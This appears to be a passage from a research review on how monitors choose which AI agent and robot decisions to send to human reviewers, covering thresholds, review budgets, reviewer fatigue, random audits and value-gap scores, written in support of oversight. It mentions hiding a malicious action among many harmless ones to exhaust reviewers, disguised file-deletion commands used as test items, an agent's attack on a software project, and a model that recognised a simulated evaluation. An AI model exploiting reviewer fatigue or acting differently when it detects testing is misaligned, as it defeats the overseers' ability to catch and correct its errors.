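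*LEASH* then keeps its thresholds fixed, which is reasonable only while the agent and its tasks stay similar. If the agent moves to harder work and 6% of its scores pass the old threshold, reviewers get 600 flags a day instead of 200. Recalculating the percentile brings the flags back to 200 a day but hides the change, because the rule flags 2% of scores however dangerous the work becomes. The team should keep counting how many scores pass the old threshold.

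When a monitor combines several signals, the budget should apply to the combined result. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) gives the example of seven fraud detectors that each flag 10% of cases and together send 47% to review. If the detectors were independent, they would send 52%. ThriftyDAgger's two triggers nearly doubled its intended rate in the same way.

The cost rule flags a decision when the expected benefit of review, p × L × q, exceeds the cost of review, c. If the error probability p is 0.02, the correction rate q is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the rule flags only decisions where the loss L is above 31.25. The table shows how this limit changes.

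| Error probability (p) | Chance of correction (q) | Smallest loss worth a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 31.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 6.25 |
| 0.002 | 0.8 | 312.5 |

Unlike the quantile rule, the cost rule can flag no decisions on a low-risk day and many on a high-risk one. But it needs calibrated gaps. If the gaps overstate every loss threefold, reviewers will get decisions with true losses as low as 10.4.

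DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive an equivalent rule for an agent that estimates its own chance of being right. If the person never makes a mistake, the agent should ask whenever that chance is below 1 − c/L, where c is the burden of a review and L is the loss from an error. When L is four times c, the threshold is 75%. An agent that overrates its chances by 10 percentage points will then ask only when its true chance is below 65%. The eight language models they tested overrated their chances in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

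Under the cost rule, less reliable reviewers should get fewer decisions, but a team that has to meet a fixed success rate may need to send them more. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how much of a business agent's work people would have to review to meet such targets. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. With less reliable reviewers, the agent could act alone only in the cases where it was most reliable.

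Most teams need both rules. If 900 decisions pass the cost rule and people can check 200, they should check the 200 with the largest p × L × q. If only 120 pass, they should check only those, because the other 80 checks would cost more than they are expected to save. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) combines the two rules by distributing fraud alerts among several reviewers to minimize the expected cost of errors within each person's capacity.

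### The cost of an interruption

Part of the effort of a check comes from the interruption. Suppose, in the same units as the benefit of a check, it takes 0.4 of effort to stop other work and understand the situation, and another 0.1 to judge each decision. Checking a single decision must then bring a benefit of more than 0.5 to justify a flag. Five neighboring decisions with benefits of 0.2 each would all fail that test, but checking them together would bring a benefit of 1.0 for 0.9 of effort. A monitor should therefore add up the benefits over a run of related decisions.

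A single threshold also causes needless switching when the score hovers around it. With a threshold of 10, the system would call the person three times if successive scores were 11, 9, 12, 8 and 11. If an intervention starts when the score rises above 10 but ends only when it falls below 5, the system would call the person once for the same scores.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) uses separate thresholds for starting and ending an intervention. Like SafeDAgger, it starts one when it predicts that the robot and the person would disagree. Once the person is in control, the robot can measure the disagreement directly, and it takes over again only when the disagreement is well below the starting threshold. In three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often on average than SafeDAgger, which uses one threshold. A trained program acted as the supervisor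 in those tasks, but the reduction was also 60% in tests with a real robot handling fabric.

ThriftyDAgger sets its threshold for ending an intervention at the median of past failure risks. If a robot hands over control at its riskiest 1% of steps, its risk must therefore fall below that median before it can continue alone. A team could use the same percentiles for a gap score. A lower ending threshold makes each intervention last longer, so fewer interruptions may still take up more of the person's time.

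### Warning people early enough

A flag is useful only if the person can understand the situation and act in time to help. Research on cars that hand control back to a driver gives some idea of how long this takes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles. In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to start controlling the car deliberately, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

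Drivers also need time to complete the maneuver. The studies recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. Where Liang and colleagues could calculate both the response time and the time left afterward, drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond and had another 6 seconds left. At the Atari agents' usual speed, those 8.65 seconds would cover about 130 decisions, but the Beamrider tests covered at most the last four decisions before a loss.

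Average response times can also mislead, because some drivers take much longer than the rest. But warning everyone earlier is risky, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's response time and adding some reserve time. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists a similar requirement to base warnings on the time a user needs to adjust to the extra work.

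A monitor can give enough warning by scoring predicted future states as well as the present one. Suppose a delivery robot is on a quiet pavement where the gap is close to zero, but there is a 30% chance that in nine seconds it will reach a crossing where a person's help would be worth 4. Calling the person now has an expected benefit of 1.2, which outweighs a penalty of 0.5 for the call. If the chance were 10%, the expected benefit would be only 0.4, and the monitor should wait.

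Such forecasts become less reliable as they look further ahead. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes robots that predict errors using a learned model of what will happen next. The researchers compared the predicted errors with the moments when an operator, watching constantly, chose to intervene. This is a sensible test of timing, but they compared examples only by eye.

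*Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) shows how failure forecasts can become less reliable outside simulation. It tested a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, the robot's monitors detected at least 99.3% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps ahead. On a physical model, predicted risk still rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs and often passed the 50% warning threshold. The thresholds needed to be reset for the physical model.

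Software agents can often pause until someone answers, which makes lead time less important. But each pause delays the task, and the team should account for that delay when deciding whether a check is worthwhile.

### When more flags catch fewer errors

Both threshold rules usually use a fixed chance of correction, but that chance may fall as reviewers' workload grows. In a hypothetical example, every flagged decision contains an equally serious error, and the chance of catching each one in review is 0.9 × exp(−n/200), where n is the total number of reviews that day.

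| Reviews in the day (n) | Chance that each review catches its error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 55 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 66 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 60 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 37 |

One person catches barely more errors with 500 reviews than with 50. The best number is 200, and it would be lower if the extra flagged decisions involved less serious errors. If two people each did 100 of the 200 reviews, they would catch 109 errors instead of the 66 that one person catches.

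In this example, a long queue makes the reviewer rush every review, including the first. If the catch rate instead fell with the number of reviews already done, 200 reviews would catch about 113 errors and 500 would catch about 165. More flags would then reduce safety only if they used up the reviewer's attention before more important flags arrived.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this second kind of fatigue. A guard for a coding agent gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows actions below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The simulated reviewer is 100% reliable for a set number of reviews, called the capacity, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th review.

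Turan ran the model on 125 actions, many chosen to be hard to judge, such as disguised commands to delete files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The table shows how many of the 83 dangerous actions in the last two groups got through.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
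|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Without fatigue, the same data led to a very different policy. Turan set the loss from allowing an action that should be blocked at 50 times the loss from a false alarm, and sending almost everything to the reviewer gave the lowest total loss. A rule that minimizes loss with a fixed q can therefore lead to far too many reviews.

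The size of the effect comes from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no real reviewer took part. The safest shares are also high because two thirds of the actions were dangerous. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the safest share would probably be much smaller.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of harmless actions to review let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent only 26% to review resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

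A team can respond by raising the threshold as the day's work accumulates. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) train a program to decide which images a person should classify, based on the image and the number of cases the person has already seen. Their simulated reviewers improve during a short warm-up and then tire. One starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. With the earlier cost and error probability, the smallest loss worth checking would rise from about 26 at 95% accuracy to 50 at 50% accuracy. For the same amount of human work, the program was more accurate than methods that ignored fatigue, but this has not been shown with people who were actually tired.

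### Measurements of approval fatigue

The best direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in the company's coding agent. It reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the automated check. Their rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

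Fatigue explains only part of this poor result, since even fresh testers missed five in six dangerous commands. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Still, if these rates applied to the earlier example, the smallest loss worth a check would rise from 31.25 to 147 at the start of a session and to 500 after 50 prompts.

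*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real work over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews.

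The agents' code may have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. But the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation but couldn't establish the cause, because they had no direct measure of code quality.

Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. These reports can't show how often such problems occur, but they suggest that a low threshold may lead people to switch the monitor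 off.

Reviewers who approve actions without checking them aren't always being careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Some may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low or the system had repeatedly succeeded.

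A long run of approvals doesn't prove that a team can raise the threshold. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of trust. A better measure is to insert a few decisions with known errors, as Anthropic did, and record how often reviewers catch them at different points in the day. The team can then limit each person's queue or rotate reviewers, which Yu and colleagues and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* both recommend.

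### Disagreement about what is risky

A threshold also depends on whose judgment of risk the team uses to set it. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three different reviewer roles, and Fleiss' kappa across the roles was 0.52. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, so 0.52 indicates moderate agreement. The model labeled 80 actions unsafe in the cautious role and only 38 in the pragmatic role, so a guard built to match the cautious role would send more than twice as many actions to review as one built to match the pragmatic role.

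People also disagree about what an agent should do. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse in each of 156 situations. All three gave the same answer in only 79. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.543 on a similar scale.

Clear instructions may help reviewers agree. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people with a detailed rubric all agreed on the safety of 70 of 84 actions. Trained experts in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 when they marked harmful steps. But harmful steps may be easier to recognize than actions that merely need permission, so training may not fully explain the better agreement.

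Before setting a threshold, a team should have several people label the same decisions and discuss any they label differently. If they disagree because the rules are unclear, clarifying the rules will help. If they disagree because they have different attitudes to risk, someone responsible for the outcome has to choose how cautious the threshold should be.

### Keeping part of the budget for random checks

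If people check only flagged decisions, they learn nothing about the errors below the threshold. The US tax authority faces the same problem. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how it audits some taxpayers because they look likely to owe money, and a separate random sample to estimate total unpaid tax. Estimates based on a model of the risk-selected cases can be biased, but even a small amount of random selection greatly reduces the bias.

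A review team could start by using 10% of its checks on randomly chosen unflagged decisions. With 200 checks a day, that is 20 random checks a day, or 400 over 20 working days. If reviewers can recognize every error and they find none in those 400 decisions, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged decisions is below about 0.75%. This is the same calculation as in simulator tests.

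The random checks can also reveal changes that the score misses. If an update raises the error rate among unflagged decisions to 2%, reviewers who catch every error have a 95% chance of finding at least one within eight working days. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would need ten days for the same chance. The team can also use the results to re-estimate the error probability and recalibrate the score.

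Reserving 20 reviews a day for random cases displaces the 20 lowest-ranked flags. If one in 50 of those flags contains an error, the team catches at most 0.4 fewer errors a day, and the loss is smaller if reviewers would have missed some of them. That loss is modest, given that a failure of the score could otherwise go unnoticed for months. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are random, because they may check those less carefully.

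The team can also check suspicious unflagged decisions more often than the rest, as in the simulator tests. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives every case a minimum chance of review and raises that chance where the automatic judgments are less reliable.

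## What people do when shown critical states

Flagging the right decision in time helps only if the reviewer then makes the right call. The benefit formula represents this with q, the chance that a reviewer corrects an error. The closest experiments come from research on explaining agents, in which people see how an agent behaves in critical states and then decide how far to trust it. These experiments give only indirect evidence about q, because none of them sent live flags to a reviewer and counted the failures that followed.

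### Wrong actions are easier to notice than missing states

Huang and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, 72 people recruited online looked at six moments from Pong and marked those where the paddle had to make a particular move. They agreed on two, both with the ball about to arrive. Each person then got one of six introductions to a Pong-playing agent and said whether they would take control from it at each of the same six moments.

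One group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. The others saw a short list of states that the agent supposedly treated as critical, with its action in each. Huang and colleagues made up five such lists. One was correct, one contained a wrong action, one lacked a critical state, and two each included a state that wasn't critical.

People who saw the wrong action trusted the agent much less than those who saw the correct list. They were also less willing to use it and more likely to think it needed help (p < 0.0001 for each). A missing state or a wrongly included one made no significant difference to these ratings. People who saw those faults took control slightly more often at the two critical moments, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

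With about 12 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects, of around 1.2 standard deviations. It therefore shows that people notice a wrong action much more easily than a missing state, but not that they ignore missing states.

Almost half of the people who had seen the agent act correctly in similar states still chose to take control at a critical moment. This does harm if the person plays worse than the agent. For example, if the agent misses 1% of balls in critical states and the person misses 5%, taking over half the time raises the overall miss rate in those states from 1% to 3%.

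People who had seen the agent take the wrong action also took control more often even at a moment that barely mattered (p < 0.01). A reviewer who sees an agent make one serious error may likewise start overruling its good decisions.

### Telling a worse car from a better one

The second study used real trained policies. Sixty people each judged two simulated cars that steered through slower highway traffic. The better car had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed about once every 640 steps. The rates were close partly because the cars could only steer, which made some crashes unavoidable. But the worse car also failed in a few simple situations that the better one handled.

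One group saw ten critical states for each car. Huang and colleagues chose these by recording 10,000 steps of driving, keeping the 10% of states with the highest scores, sorting them into ten clusters of similar states and taking the highest-scoring state from each. A second group watched a minute of ordinary driving, and a third saw randomly chosen states. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations, seven of them critical.

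Only the people who had seen critical states took control from the worse car significantly more than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also trusted the worse car less, but that difference wasn't significant. The takeover result combines all seven situations, so it doesn't show that people took over in the ones where the worse car failed.

Seeing critical states also made people less likely than those in the other two groups to take control of *either* car. They could tell the cars apart better, but they were less ready to intervene with the car that needed it more. Nobody drove in the experiment, so it can't show which effect would have mattered more for safety.

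### Comparing the agent's list with one's own

Huang and colleagues also propose using the list to check whether an agent understands its task. Before using a robot, a person compares the states it treats as critical with the ones they would have chosen. If a car's list doesn't include red lights, the person can refuse to ride in it. If the list includes pedestrians on crosswalks but not pedestrians crossing elsewhere, the person may accept the car and be ready to take over when someone crosses outside a crosswalk.

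A person who notices that a danger is missing from the list can therefore spot a problem in advance, even if the danger's gap is too small to raise a flag later.

However, the comparison is difficult for the reviewer, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewer must know the task well, think of dangers that nobody has shown them, and guess from a few examples what else the agent treats as critical. A red light could be missing from a list of ten states because the agent's action-value gap there is small, or because another braking scene in the same cluster scored higher. The Pong study also suggests that people respond only weakly to a missing state, even in a very simple game.

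A team could make the task easier by having the reviewer first list the dangerous situations they can think of. A developer then sets up each one in a simulator and measures the action-value gap. Any listed situation with a small gap appears in the results, so the reviewer no longer has to notice that it is missing from the critical states.

It is less clear what to do when an agent performs well but has a strange list of critical states. Huang and colleagues suspect that such an agent shouldn't be trusted, because it will probably fail in some situations outside its training, but they leave the question open.

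### Videos of high-gap moments

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the action-value gap to make short videos that help people judge an agent without watching whole games. The program runs 50 games, calculates the gap at every step and keeps the five moments with the largest gaps. Each becomes a 40-step clip that includes the steps just before and after. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids repetition by comparing each new moment with the most similar clip already chosen, and replacing that clip only if the new gap is larger.

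The videos showed three Pac-Man agents, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points a game. Forty people watched videos of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with clips of high-gap states as with random clips. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with random clips would be right about 78% of the time with high-gap ones.

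Clips from the start of a game did far worse. They were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and looked reckless.

In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with the standard videos as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the more varied ones. The variety helped most in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. People often explained that choice by mentioning a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

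These results are good evidence that large gaps help select informative moments. But in the second experiment, people made better choices with the standard videos than with random clips without being any more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out. So reviewers can't reliably judge whether they have seen enough.

A weak agent may also give low importance scores to states that people would consider important, and its video will then leave them out. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may also behave alike in the states that both score as important but differ greatly elsewhere. Their videos could then look similar even if one agent is much better overall.

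### Letting people ask their own questions

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers search for clips instead of choosing the clips for them. Viewers use menus to describe what they want to see, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4, and the system finds matching clips in a library of recorded driving. In a usability study, 38 people without special training answered six multiple-choice questions about such searches. On four of the questions, about 90% of participants were right, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

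A smaller study asked 13 graduate students to find a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to crash. Participants first watched two sample videos and guessed what triggered the change. Eight then tested their guesses with ASQ-IT, and the other five used videos chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. An exact answer scored 3 points and an unrelated one scored 0.

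| Measure | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the first guess | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was exact | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of videos watched while testing guesses | 30 | 47 |

The groups are too small to show which system is better overall, and the researcher who interviewed the participants had helped to design ASQ-IT. The participants' mistakes are still informative. Four of the five people using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV included the exact trigger in their first guesses, but three abandoned it for a vaguer answer. They couldn't call up the clips they needed to test it.

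They also complained that the videos often showed moments close to a crash but not what had led to it. A large gap can mark the last chance to avoid a collision, but the reviewer needs to see the earlier event that caused the trouble. A flag is therefore more useful if the reviewer can replay the preceding steps and search for similar cases. Amitai and colleagues suggest that people could start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then use ASQ-IT to investigate.

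### Written summaries

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) replaced video with text. They recorded 50 attempts by an agent, converted each observation and action into words, and had a language model describe the agent's habits. The agents in their user study had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. One moved efficiently towards its goal, one could see only the squares close to it, and one acted at random.

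Of the 192 people in the final analysis, 75.5% said the text explained the agent's behavior better than a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video did. But when they had to match a summary to one of three agents, the text gave no significant advantage for any agent, though it made people significantly more confident about the short-sighted one. As with the Pac-Man videos, confidence didn't reflect accuracy, so a team that chooses a review screen by asking people which they prefer could pick one that doesn't improve their decisions.

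Text can also introduce errors. Six graduate students who trained agents themselves compared the summaries with videos of the agents. The summaries averaged 0.82 on a scale where a fully supported point counted as 1 and a partly supported one as 0.5. One summary described an agent as frequently checking for walls, but none of the students who judged that summary had seen this behavior. Reviewers should therefore be able to open the recorded steps behind each statement in a summary.

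### When people step in without a flag

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded when people chose to take over from a robot as it worked, whereas in all the studies above, a program chose the moments or people searched for them afterwards. Eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. A person was in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps.

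To analyze the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used its values to judge the robot's behavior. The gap in value between the robot's current action and the best one was about the same whether or not people took over. People tended instead to step in after the value of the robot's state had levelled off or fallen over several steps.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. It predicts that a takeover is likely when

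V(current state) − V(state k steps earlier) < δ

where V is the expert's estimate of a state's value, k is the number of steps to look back, and δ is the least progress that people will tolerate. They tested the rule on recordings that they hadn't used to set it.

| Basis for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at people's actual rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
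| Quality of the robot's current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong. Some of its advantage may come from reaction time, since a person who notices one bad action will take over a few steps later. Participants were supposed to intervene when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making too little progress, which may also have encouraged them to watch for stalling. The comparison doesn't directly test the action-value gap, because it used the quality of the chosen action instead.

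Other evidence suggests that people use several cues. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot as it explored an area. Novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to progress, and some participants waited a set time for the robot to recover. Many also reacted to walls, narrow passages and dead ends, which a person can recognize from a single view.

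*MILE* (2025) predicts whether a person will take over from a robot, based on what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do. In tests with a real robot, it was more accurate than a trained classifier or always predicting no takeover, but the tests didn't compare it with a rule based on progress. If people's expectations do affect whether they take over, that would help explain why showing them a car's critical states changed their readiness to take control.

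The choice of rule also matters for research. Many developers test their methods with simulated supervisors that react to single bad actions, as the expert in Cai and colleagues' driving experiments did. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well robots performed after training with real people. A simulated supervisor that reacted to slow progress produced the same ranking, but one that reacted to single actions did not.

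### How good the corrections were

The same recordings give a rare measurement of what happens after a person takes over. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal, and 83% made slower progress than the expert policy would have. People did better when demonstrating the whole task. Their actions there implied a route to the goal 1.9 times as long as the best one, compared with 3.2 times for corrections.

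Some of these corrections may have been better than they look, because the expert's values are learned estimates, and people sometimes used a different but workable method, such as grasping an object from the other side. The controls were also simplified, and the robot was still learning. Even so, the figures are evidence against assuming that q is close to 1 whenever a person responds to a flag.

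The handover itself can also cause harm. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which a mismatch between the person's hand position and the robot's made the robot jerk and perform worse afterwards. A team that uses reviewers' corrections to retrain an agent or recalibrate its scores should therefore check a sample of them. Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as hints about what to try rather than examples to copy exactly.

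### Adding recent history to a one-state score

A gap score calculated from one state can miss the problems people notice most easily. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from finishing a task and keeps failing to grasp a mug. With a reward of 1 at the end and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best action is worth 0.818 and one that wastes two steps is worth 0.802, so the gap is only 0.016. The gap is the same after 30 failed steps, even though a competent robot would have finished by then and someone watching would have taken over.

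The opposite happens in the earlier example of a ring well aligned with its peg, where the gap is large but the robot needs almost no help. A reviewer who gets this flag sees steady progress and no obvious reason to intervene. After many such flags, reviewers could ignore the next one.

A monitor shouldn't simply copy the timing of human takeovers, because a warning issued only after progress stops can come too late. A large action-value gap can appear earlier, so a monitor could flag a decision when the gap is large and other evidence suggests a likely error. It could also flag a decision when progress has stalled, regardless of the size of the gap.

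A fixed threshold on the progress signal would make a robot far from its goal look slower than one nearby, even if both progressed at the same rate. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, ten good steps raise the value by about 0.04 when the robot starts 100 steps from its goal, but by 0.10 when it starts ten steps away. When Teegavarapu and colleagues measure the quality of corrections, they avoid this problem by using logarithms to convert values back into steps. A monitor could do the same.

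It also needs a source of values that can detect a lack of progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues had an expert policy for each task, which a team supervising a new robot usually won't have. Reward-DAgger instead estimates progress from camera images, and *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a trigger that tracks value and risk over time. In recordings of three of the tasks in *UniIntervene*, the robot slowed down during contact or while trying to regain its grip, then resumed its path towards the goal.

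The reviewer's screen should show the same history. For a robot, that could be a short replay, the recent trend in estimated progress, and its proposed next action. The replay should go back far enough to show when progress stopped, which may be well before the step that triggered the flag.

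## Applying the gap to language-model agents

A monitor can list or sample the movements available to a robot or game-playing agent, but a language-model agent writes its next action as text, often as a call to a tool such as a command line, web browser or email program. Models build text from word fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a command of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms, so no monitor can check them all to find the best and the worst.

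The monitor has to compare plausible actions. An agent with a command line could erase the disk at almost any step, so the worst possible text is as poor a baseline as the swerve on the empty road. The easiest way to get plausible actions is to sample several from the agent itself, but the sample can leave out the alternative that matters. If an agent would take the same bad action 95% of the time, five samples have a 77% chance of containing nothing else, and the gap is then zero. Some samples may also have the same effect, for example two commands that run the same tests. A monitor should therefore group candidates by their effect and add others, such as actions from a second model and the option of asking the user.

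The monitor then needs a value for each candidate, and most deployed agents don't supply one. ArCHer and Turn-PPO, two training methods mentioned in *T2SPO* (2026), do train a critic to estimate the expected return at each turn. But a customer who uses a model through an API normally receives only its text. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) notes that many of these services provide token probabilities only after the model has finished writing, or not at all, which makes entropy hard to use as a live substitute. The two main ways left to estimate a gap are to run each candidate to the end and observe the outcome, or to train a separate model to score steps.

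### Running each candidate to the end

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, which researchers developed for reasoning problems with a known answer:

value of a step ≈ number of successful continuations ÷ number of continuations tried

With five candidate actions and eight runs each, one decision takes 40 runs. If a candidate's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its estimated rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/8), or 0.18. The standard error of the difference between two such candidates is 0.25, which gives a 95% margin of ±0.49. A candidate that succeeds in six runs out of eight is therefore not reliably better than one that succeeds in three out of eight.

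| Runs per candidate | Total runs for five candidates | 95% margin on the difference between two | Average gap if all five are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | ±0.49 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 250 | ±0.20 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 1,000 | ±0.10 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 4,000 | ±0.05 | 0.04 |

The values in the last column are inflated in the same way that noise inflates learned values. With eight runs each, only a very large gap is worth a reviewer's attention.

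Assessing a decision takes more computation when the task is longer. Halfway through a 50-step task, 40 runs to the end take about 1,000 steps. Assessing every decision in the task takes about 50,000 steps, a thousand times as many as the task itself. Few teams could run that many steps for live decisions, but they could assess a few hundred saved decisions this way and use the results to test a score that takes less computation.

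Rare disasters are even harder to find. If an action causes serious harm 1% of the time, eight runs have a 92% chance of showing none. The common shortcut of labeling a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds makes the problem worse. With eight continuations, an action that works half the time has a 99.6% chance of getting the same label as one that always works. The label can identify positions that are already lost, but it hides most of the gap between actions.

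*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that agents send emails and delete files, and that nobody can rewind such actions to test an alternative. A sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the working environment, partly solves this because people can use it to test whether a command erases a database without risking the real one. Testing how a customer would react to an email also requires simulating the customer, and the accuracy of the estimated value then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

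The agent may also notice that it is in a simulation. If it behaves differently there, it has, in effect, a different policy, so the sandbox gives values for the wrong policy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem when it investigated an agent's attack on a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted several models from a summary of the work so far, while another program invented the responses to their tool calls. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

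### Models that score each step

A process reward model is a separate model that scores the intermediate steps of a task. Once trained, it can score five candidates in five passes instead of 40 runs, and a monitor can subtract the lowest score from the highest. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains one for agents by temporal-difference learning, which AIM also uses to spread values to earlier steps. *AgentPRM* also describes an alternative, IPR, which explores from every step and averages the rewards. IPR avoids some errors in learned values but again requires repeated runs.

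Such models are difficult to build for the agents that need them most. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* gives two reasons besides irreversible actions: human labels for individual steps are very expensive, and a model trained for one environment often fails in another. It proposes a score that needs no separate model. Many developers train an agent by rewarding good results while penalising it for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version before this training. If the training works perfectly, the advantage of an action is

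advantage = β × log(probability under the trained agent ÷ probability under the reference model)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The difference between two actions' advantages is the gap between their values. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has made one action 20 times as likely and another half as likely, the gap is 0.1 × log(40), or about 0.37.

This score takes little work to compute if the team can read both models' probabilities. But it comes from the same training as the agent, so it misses the same harms and mistakes. Real training also stops well short of perfect, so the gap can't be converted into reward at a fixed rate. The same is true of the log-probability score for game-playing agents.

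Most of the accuracy figures come from a different task, finding the step that caused a failure after it has happened. *FALAT* (2026) does this by tracing dependencies between steps. Its best version identified the exact step in 46.0% of a set of algorithm-generated failures and 29.1% of a harder, hand-crafted set. The best language model working alone, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 38.8% and 18.9%. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* reports that its score was nearly as accurate as a method trained specifically for this task.

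Live monitoring is harder, because it has to work without information about whether the run will fail or what the agent will do next. But a flag one step away from the error might be as useful to a reviewer as an exact match, and models much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 now exist. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides a more direct test. It measures how well models reproduce people's labels of how effective each step taken by a tool-using agent was. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can judge how much is at stake at each step, since an ineffective step may be harmless and the most important step in a task may be an effective one.

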